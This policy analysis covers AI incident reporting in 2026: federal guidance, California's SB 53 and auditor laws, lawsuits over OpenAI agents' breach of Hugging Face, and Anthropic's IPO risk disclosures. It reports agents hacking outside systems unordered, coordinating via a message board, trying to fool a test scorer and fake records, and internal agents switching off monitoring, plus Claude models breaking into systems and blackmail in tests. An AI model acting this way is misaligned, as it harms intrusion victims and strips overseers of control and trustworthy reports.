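The White House then moved towards regular reporting. In October its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and act quickly to repair any harm. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. The next day three federal agencies published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents in training and testing (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The guidance is voluntary, even though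 the task force had said that developers must disclose incidents.

Hoefer presents this as a sequel to Anthropic's report on the visa forms, but Trump had unveiled the task force some days before that report came out, so the report cannot explain why the task force exists. The report may have prompted the demand for immediate disclosure. However, Anderson writes in *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* that Anthropic had also briefed the White House directly about the cases involving government agencies, and officials could have made the same demand after a private briefing.

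The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions, without instructions to do so, that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has set. The definition excludes incidents that an attacker causes, for example by planting instructions for the agent to read. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Developers can report both to the agencies. The guidance also calls for them to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting.

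Under this definition, a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. OpenAI would therefore probably have had an incident to report in late May, more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the strongest argument for including internal events. But such events get reported only if the people who see them recognise them and pass them on, which did not happen in May.

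Australia may go further. The Tribune's *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack by rogue AI agent* reports that the government began a rapid review of what AI companies must report and whether existing law is adequate, and that OpenAI agreed to send its chief strategy officer to answer a parliamentary committee's questions on 6 October. The review itself creates no new duty, but it responded directly to late disclosure, and it is not clear that any of the American measures did.

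### "Rogue" models and the base rate

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who had criticised the Mythos announcement in April, objected to calling OpenAI's models "rogue". The word came more from the press than from the company. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the word to OpenAI, but quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying only that there had been "a significant security incident during evaluation".

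Critics of the word "rogue" have a good case. People at OpenAI told the models to hack, switched off safeguards, set some tasks with no known solution, allowed agents to run for days, and decided in June not to stop them. "Rogue" makes this sound like something the models did to the company. But a purely operational explanation is incomplete, because the agents' instructions limited them to one intended weakness in a test program, and some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised before joining it. Anthropic offered an operational explanation for its own incidents and then withdrew it. Both companies had faulty containment and models that exploited it, and fixing only one of these problems would leave them exposed to the other.

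Another complaint is that the coverage makes such behaviour seem common, because readers see one alarming story after another and never hear about the uneventful tests. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Its larger search found seven among 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts, not because the models had become thousands of times safer. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to need a second look.

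The complaint is fair, but neither figure is a useful estimate of the risk. Readers need to know how often models misbehave when they have the opportunity. The 700 agents that attacked during OpenAI's July tests were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands tested, but more than half of those that found the message board. Averaging across runs also treats them as independent, but these agents recruited one another.

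### When a candid report becomes evidence

Hoefer identifies a legal risk in good incident reports, which set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Other developers need that information to avoid the same accident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it to prove negligence. The risk will grow as reports improve. OpenAI's report contains an obvious example, the decision of 27 June. A company lawyer who reads the report might well advise the next developer to publish less, or to let fewer people write things down.

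Companies appear to take this risk into account already. OpenAI ran its response with outside lawyers and hired technical experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist them. Companies often use this arrangement to keep parts of an investigation confidential in court, though OpenAI may have had other reasons. The investigators from METR and Redwood had a related fear that people like them would be denied access if OpenAI suffered bad consequences.

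Silence carries legal and political risks too. OpenAI's delay in disclosing an intrusion in Australia led to an apology, a government review and a summons-like appearance before parliament, although the intrusion had exposed no individual's medical records. A developer also cannot count on keeping an incident quiet when the victim has its own logs, as Hugging Face did. The temptation to stay silent is greatest when the victims have noticed nothing, as with the two organisations Anthropic first reached in July.

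GovAI has recommended finding ways to encourage candid, early reporting. One possibility is to bar the use of promptly filed reports in court. That might have led OpenAI to report the May sighting sooner. But it would deprive the people whose systems the models entered of evidence, and Hugging Face has as much interest as any regulator in knowing what OpenAI's staff saw six weeks before the attack.

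## California's SB 53 and other laws that compel disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Singer and Phillips-Robins's *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) describes it as the first U.S. law to address catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Companies must now publish some of the documents that they used to publish voluntarily, and the state can seek penalties if they mislead the public or break their own safety policies. But the law does not require anyone outside a company to check what the company publishes. It also covers AI incidents, but when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, state officials said that OpenAI did not have to report the breach under it.

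### What companies must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its requirements apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

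A computing threshold is precise, but outsiders cannot easily measure how much computation a developer used, and a developer with more efficient methods could train a dangerous model below the limit. The law partly addresses these problems by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify which models the definitions cover.

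A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. The law mostly leaves the content to the developer. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

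Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information is enough. A developer releases a model when it lets any third party use it, unless the access is mainly for development or testing. Google could therefore no longer justify a delay like the 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the launch "experimental". Grok 4.5 reportedly launched without a model card in July 2026, but this did not necessarily break the law. If the model was above the computing threshold, SpaceXAI had to publish a summary of its risk assessments by launch day, but it could have done so in another document.

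Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore check a redaction later, although no one is required to do so.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. This ban should make reassurances more informative by making false ones riskier, but only if companies expect to be caught.

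### What companies tell the state in confidence

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This is the law's main provision on models that developers never release. Only officials who need the summaries may see them, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

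Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The public cannot request these reports either. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary without company names.

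Lawmakers reasoned that publishing the reports could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. Confidentiality may also encourage companies to write more. However, it prevents outsiders from comparing the reports with a company's public statements to help judge whether those statements are selective.

Employees are another possible source of information. A developer may not stop staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, or punish them for doing so. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel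 for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Luskin (2025) objected in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that these rules exclude contractors, consultants, outside auditors and staff whose jobs do not directly concern such incidents. An engineer who came across the OpenAI agents' message board in May might not have qualified, although the state's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. SB 53 also does not protect conversations with journalists, so the Anthropic and OpenAI employees who spoke to Axios in November could not rely on it.

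### Making companies keep their own promises

Before SB 53 took effect in 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked only embarrassment. The law requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

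Enforcing a company's promises also gives it a reason to promise less. In 2025 xAI exceeded its own numerical limit on dishonesty. Under SB 53, exceeding a limit like that could lead to a penalty, and a lawyer could prove the violation by comparing two numbers. A promise to keep dishonesty "acceptably low" would be much harder to enforce. The law requires companies to describe their thresholds in a framework but does not require the thresholds to be numerical.

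A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause in February 2026. The reasons Anthropic gave had nothing to do with the law, so the case is not evidence that SB 53 caused the change.

The first public accusation under the law depended on the interpretation of vague wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, it was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "High" category for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring any model in that category to have extra safeguards against misbehaviour, such as deceiving its operators or sabotaging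 safety research, and said OpenAI did not appear to have applied them.

OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI also said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

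The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the dispute has apparently not led to a public ruling. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. The passage's ambiguity helped OpenAI's defence, though there is no evidence that the company wrote it vaguely on purpose. Other companies' lawyers could conclude that vague wording is easier to defend.

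### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The breach clearly did not fit three of them.

| Reportable incident | What happened at Hugging Face | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or injury | Agents took credentials, code and some internal data, but nobody was hurt | No |
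| Harm from a catastrophic risk: over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | The financial harm was limited | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Each condition is open to argument | Disputed |

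In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the fourth kind of incident for the Institute for Law and AI in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI but might equally have used every available means to finish a task. Reports in August that agents had tried to fool the test's scorer and fake records strengthened the case for deception, but a lawyer could still argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring.

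The law's exception for tests probably did not apply, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that it covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The text excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill.

Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, materially greater catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to meet. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it fell far short of the disasters the law describes. But hundreds of agents had worked together on an attack that nobody had ordered, which could reasonably make someone more worried about a worse one.

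At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it leaves unclear which reporting condition the breach did not meet.

A later disclosure fits the fourth category better. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These agents were deployed inside the company, so the exception for tests may not apply. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI also reported this to the state, because such reports are confidential.

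Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer has to know too much before it must report anything. Whether a model deceived anyone, or whether an event points to a greater risk of catastrophe, may become clear only after an investigation, which a report is supposed to prompt. Reports required only for mass harm would also add little to what officials hear on the news. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events that are surprising, that indicate advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security.

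A wider rule would produce more reports, many of them unimportant. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by letting companies send a brief notice first and details later, and combine or anonymise some reports. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and to adjust the rules. A short statement like the one SB 53 requires would not have revealed that OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June.

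### What a lawsuit could reveal

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has broader powers than the Office of Emergency Services. His office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. His office said in the complaint that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

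OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. It denied obstructing the investigation and said it knew of no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach. The 80 cases come from OpenAI's own account and may include many minor ones, so the figure is not a count of attacks.

The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. The state's other requests pose a bigger threat to OpenAI. They include ordering it to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

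The case might also produce a fuller account of the breach. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, said this could happen through discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). That account would go beyond the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which had agreed not to assess how OpenAI responded. A settlement before trial could keep much of the evidence private.

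The state used OpenAI's disclosures in its complaint, which lends some support to the fear that plaintiffs will use candid reports against the companies that publish them. But the state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little and misleading the public about safety, so the suit does not show that staying silent would protect a company from legal action.

### Trust, but who verifies?

The strongest argument for SB 53 is that it helps lawmakers learn before they commit to stricter rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the governor, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, developed the argument. Rules that come too early may lock in methods that do not work, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. Under SB 53, companies that understand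 the technology design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and governments can use what they learn to write better rules.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can keep up. The events of 2026 give this argument some support, since officials in 2025 would have struggled to write a sensible rule about agents that leave each other messages in shared software.

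However, companies volunteered much of that evidence, and victims or reporters revealed some of the rest. SB 53 did not require a report on the event that taught lawmakers the most. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of them have since taken jobs that give them a stake in the question, including one at Anthropic and one at California's Office of Emergency Services. An adviser to the study works at OpenAI.

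Critics think SB 53 relies on what developers disclose and postpones independent verification. The 2025 expert report had itself concluded that the industry needed independent evaluation. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had previously written a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Newsom later signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models.

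Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. It is less certain that the bill would have prevented the breach. A shutdown switch would not have helped on 27 June, because OpenAI's staff could already have stopped the test and chose not to. An auditor might have noticed that alarms were not reaching the right people, but a yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that developed over six weeks.

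### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors, and from 2029 only those registered may assess whether an AI company's internal controls meet state law. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or take a job when they have an interest that could reasonably impair their objectivity. They must describe the limits of each audit and keep their records for at least ten years. SB 813 lets auditors with proven expertise in AI risk apply for the higher status of independent verification organisation.

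Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. SB 813 instead offers an incentive: a company sued over harm from its model can present an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. This may encourage careful companies to get audits and others to look for a lenient auditor. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that California was creating its own auditing rules before national and international standards were ready.

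Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to implement the auditor laws sooner and recommend stronger ones. He asked them to consider mandatory checks of safety frameworks and wider incident reporting. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) presents the order as a response to the hacking incidents and growing public alarm. This is good evidence that news of the incidents influenced a government, although Newsom was also responding to warnings from AI researchers and executives and, as a likely presidential candidate, had political reasons to act.

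On 18 November, a panel of four experts recommended requiring independent testing throughout training and release, cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and letting the state order an emergency shutdown. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors.

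The panel also suggested that the state, rather than the developer, might choose who evaluates each company. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the main evaluators, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that they can keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An auditor chosen by the state would have less reason to worry about whether the company would work with it again.

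These were still proposals in early December. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### Other states, Europe and Washington

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws and define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so all three laws have the same gap. The European Union has a code of practice that helps companies meet their duties under its AI Act. In a letter to California, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would sign the code and asked the state not to duplicate it.

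| Jurisdiction | Main duties | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish frameworks and model reports; report critical incidents | No compulsory audit; few near misses covered |
| New York and Illinois | Similar duties on transparency, frameworks and incidents | Same narrow definition of an incident |
| European Union | Similar safety duties, including incident reports to EU authorities | No compulsory outside investigation; no routine sharing of lessons between developers |
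| United States, federal | No general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour; laws on investors, consumers and data breaches may apply | A company may find alarming behaviour in a test and have no clear duty to report it |

OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. That report does little to help other developers if its lessons don't reach them. US federal law leaves a wider gap, because a company that finds dangerous behaviour before anyone is harmed may not have to tell any federal agency, as CNA explained in September.

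GovAI proposed seven ways to close these gaps. The first two would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. The third would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, so that a company could not exclude its own response from scrutiny.

GovAI wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it, because Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible when it announced its breach. GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve. Without such rules, officials have to ask developers to preserve data after an incident, as 15 other states did when they demanded that OpenAI keep its Hugging Face records.

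GovAI's sixth proposal is to pilot legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Its last proposal would require developers to plan repairs and share lessons across the industry, with follow-up checks that they had made the changes. OpenAI's repairs in July failed within about a day. An inspector would have to be working inside the company already to catch a failure that quickly. Newsom's September order asked officials to study that arrangement.

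## Warnings to the public and to investors before Anthropic's share sale

Besides new laws such as SB 53, a company that offers shares to the American public must obey a 1933 law that requires it to give investors a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Over the previous five months, it and OpenAI had warned the public that AI might soon improve itself faster than people could control it. Anthropic told the public and investors many of the same things, but emphasized different points to each.

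### What the companies told the public

On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft of the filing to regulators. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Anthropic wrote that this was not inevitable but could arrive before most institutions were ready.

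Part of its evidence was public. The length of task that models could complete alone had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before, and METR had found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle at least 16 hours of work. The more striking figures were internal. Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic added in May, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a staff poll, the median estimate among 130 researchers was that Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output, and the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Anthropic deserves credit for these caveats, but it sells Claude to programmers and had a commercial reason to publish such figures whatever it thought of the danger.

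The essay also made forecasts, some specific enough to check. Anthropic thought that AI could become able to do tasks lasting days in 2026 and tasks lasting weeks in 2027. By September OpenAI had announced a system that could do research tasks that would take a skilled person several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The first forecast seems to have come true, if OpenAI's description is accurate.

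News reports made the June statements sound stronger than they were. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause, but in the sentence Scientific American (2026) quoted, the company said only that it would be good for the world "to have the option" to slow down or pause. Altman and Pachocki (2026) predicted in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, which Daily Sabah reported as a prediction of recursive self-improvement by that date. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* pointed out that this was a retreat from the company's earlier goal of full automation. Altman and Pachocki also proposed an international body that could slow development. A few days earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies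 acting alone, must set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

In mid-September, Amodei (2026) stopped discussing options and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

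Both of Amodei's reasons were factual claims with some outside support. METR and Redwood Research had already studied the attack, and METR later found evidence of the acceleration in Anthropic's internal data. His botnet forecast was an opinion, and he presented it as one. He gave no calculation for the 6 to 12 months, and because he wrote only that a swarm "could" do this, a year in which it didn't happen would not prove him wrong.

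| Claim | Kind | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview can handle at least 16 hours of work (Anthropic, June) | Fact | METR, which ran the test |
| Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's new code (Anthropic, June) | Fact | People with inside access |
| AI may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028 (Altman and Pachocki, June) | Forecast | Hard to score, because "significant" could mean many things |
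| The median OpenAI researcher who uses coding agents consumes over $600 of computing a day at customer prices (OpenAI, September) | Fact | People with inside access |
| AI progress has sped up since the summer (Amodei, September) | Fact | METR, later, with inside access |
| A swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months (Amodei, September) | Forecast | Nobody, unless it happens |
| Anthropic has delayed its next big training run to January (Amodei, November) | Fact | Evaluators working inside the company |

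OpenAI published its figure on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026). *Research acceleration* argued that the public needs to know how AI is speeding up research inside the companies, as well as about particular risks and incidents, and that the law should require every developer to publish such data. This would help with the inside facts in the table. A single company's figure for code or computing is hard to interpret, but the same figure from every company each quarter would reveal a sudden jump.

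### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warned that people could use its models to build weapons or attack computer systems, that its safeguards could fail, and that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that governments might treat its models as sentient, which could restrict how the company uses them.

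Most of the alarming material in Anthropic's filing was already public. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* highlighted the disclosure that four Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems, and that one had gained administrator access and read someone's private information. Anthropic had begun reporting those break-ins in July, and in September it said it had blocked accounts whose work could have supported biological weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* noted that the filing also covered a case from September 2025 in which, Anthropic says, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its coding tool against roughly 30 targets.

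Readers could learn less about blackmail from the prospectus than from the May 2025 system card. NDTV took the prospectus to mean that some models had already engaged in "behavior resembling blackmail". IBTimes UK, in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, took the passage to be about future models and said Anthropic was not alleging that Claude behaves this way now. The system card left no such doubt because it reported how often Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail and in what invented scenario.

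The new information was mainly about money and strategy. Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the core business plan was "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had told the public that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Both statements can be sincere, since a company may think a process is dangerous and still believe it must not fall behind. But someone who read only the September essay would not have known how much of Anthropic's future depends on recursive self-improvement.

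Investors also learned what a long slowdown might cost. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, found that Anthropic had agreements for around $450 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. Its income depends largely on how much customers use its models. If it stopped releasing better models and customers left, it would still owe the money. An outsider can learn more from these agreements about whether Anthropic would pause than from any general statement of concern.

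Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He complained that existential risk appeared only briefly and in the passive voice. In one passage, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised such concerns, without saying whether it shared them. But in September, Amodei had written in the first person and named a period when he thought catastrophe was possible. A September draft of the filing did not state how much the company spends on safety research, according to Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing*. Earlier that month, Anthropic had said publicly that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

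### Why a prospectus lists everything

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstates or omits a material fact. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A warning in the filing also helps the company, because investors who later lose money will struggle to argue that they were not told about the risk.

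Leaving out a risk can therefore be very expensive, while adding one takes only a paragraph. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The general warnings are therefore almost worthless as evidence that the danger is high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lawyers would include the sentence about catastrophic risk 95% of the time if the danger were high and 90% of the time if it were low. A reader who thought there was a 30% chance of high danger before seeing the sentence should raise that to about 31%.

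The law does more to make specific statements reliable. If Anthropic had invented a break-in or hidden a large debt, investors could have sued. They can also sue when a company describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a US appeals court let such a suit proceed against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had allegedly kept warning of possible security problems after finding a real one. The risk of such a suit gives Anthropic's lawyers a strong reason to disclose actual break-ins, so it is odd that two news outlets could disagree about whether the blackmail had occurred.

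Legal caution explains only part of the length of Anthropic's list of risks. In the main body of the September draft, risks took up about 80 of 261 pages. Anthropic's rival SpaceX used only 38 of 277, Axadle reported. Anthropic may have had more risks to disclose, or more cautious lawyers. It also courts business customers by emphasising safety, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* suggested that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential was in some ways the company's main selling point.

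### Marketing, capture and distraction

Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, said in June that OpenAI's and Anthropic's talk of a slowdown sounded like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to address the public backlash against AI. Both companies had just filed to sell shares, which is consistent with his claim. But OpenAI had been asking for an international authority since 2023, and Amodei had published warnings for years. The share sales may explain why the companies repeated their warnings when they did, but cannot explain why they held those views long before.

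Marcus's charge is more convincing about Anthropic's promises than about its warnings. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic's June proposal for a pause applied only if no competitor would use it to get ahead, a condition few people expect to be met soon. Until competitors agree, the proposal doesn't require Anthropic to give up anything.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's leading AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of regulatory capture. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the accusation but judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Sacks and Marcus suspect motives that are hard to reconcile, because a company trying to calm the public would not normally also try to frighten the government.

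In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he writes, but argues that all the September proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would require rivals to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

The details of the rules a company asks for are a better guide to whether it seeks regulatory capture than its tone is. A company seeking capture would want a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protects companies that comply from lawsuits. Before the share sale, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked, and critics including Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that it would override significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. He took the opposite position in his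 November essay, as Mowshowitz recorded in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei argued that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, that obeying it should not shield a company from liability, and that the government should be able to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's. These positions are hard to reconcile with seeking capture, although costly rules are always easier for a rich company to meet than for a small one.

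Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, told Daily Sabah that the real danger is present-day job losses, surveillance and concentration of power, not the distant threats that the companies keep raising. Amodei's September essay partly meets this objection, since it lists serious economic disruption and misuse alongside loss of control. But he proposed a detailed plan for slowing AI down and nothing comparable for people who lose their jobs.

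Anthropic answers critics who doubt its motives by pointing to its commercial sacrifices. In a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei wrote that the company's biology filters are so strict that competitors advertise their own looser ones. He said Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos-class models until June, and that it turns away customers under Chinese control. Calvin's own list had included $500 billion in computing deals and a letter to Congress, later withdrawn in part, that blamed the break-ins on a misconfiguration. No one has shown either list to be inaccurate, and together they describe a company that accepts commercial disadvantages for the sake of safety when it can still keep competing.

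### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic would do without waiting for a law. The company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which gave outsiders an action to compare with its statements. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had moved more than 100 staff from building capabilities to work on alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

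Anthropic's announcement that it would delay training its latest model went slightly beyond what investors had been led to expect. Mowshowitz had understood from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* noted that the announcement came 11 days after a share sale that raised $81 billion. The timing counts against the idea that the delay was an advertisement for the shares, because an advertisement would have come before the sale. It is also what one would expect if Anthropic feared the news would lower the share price.

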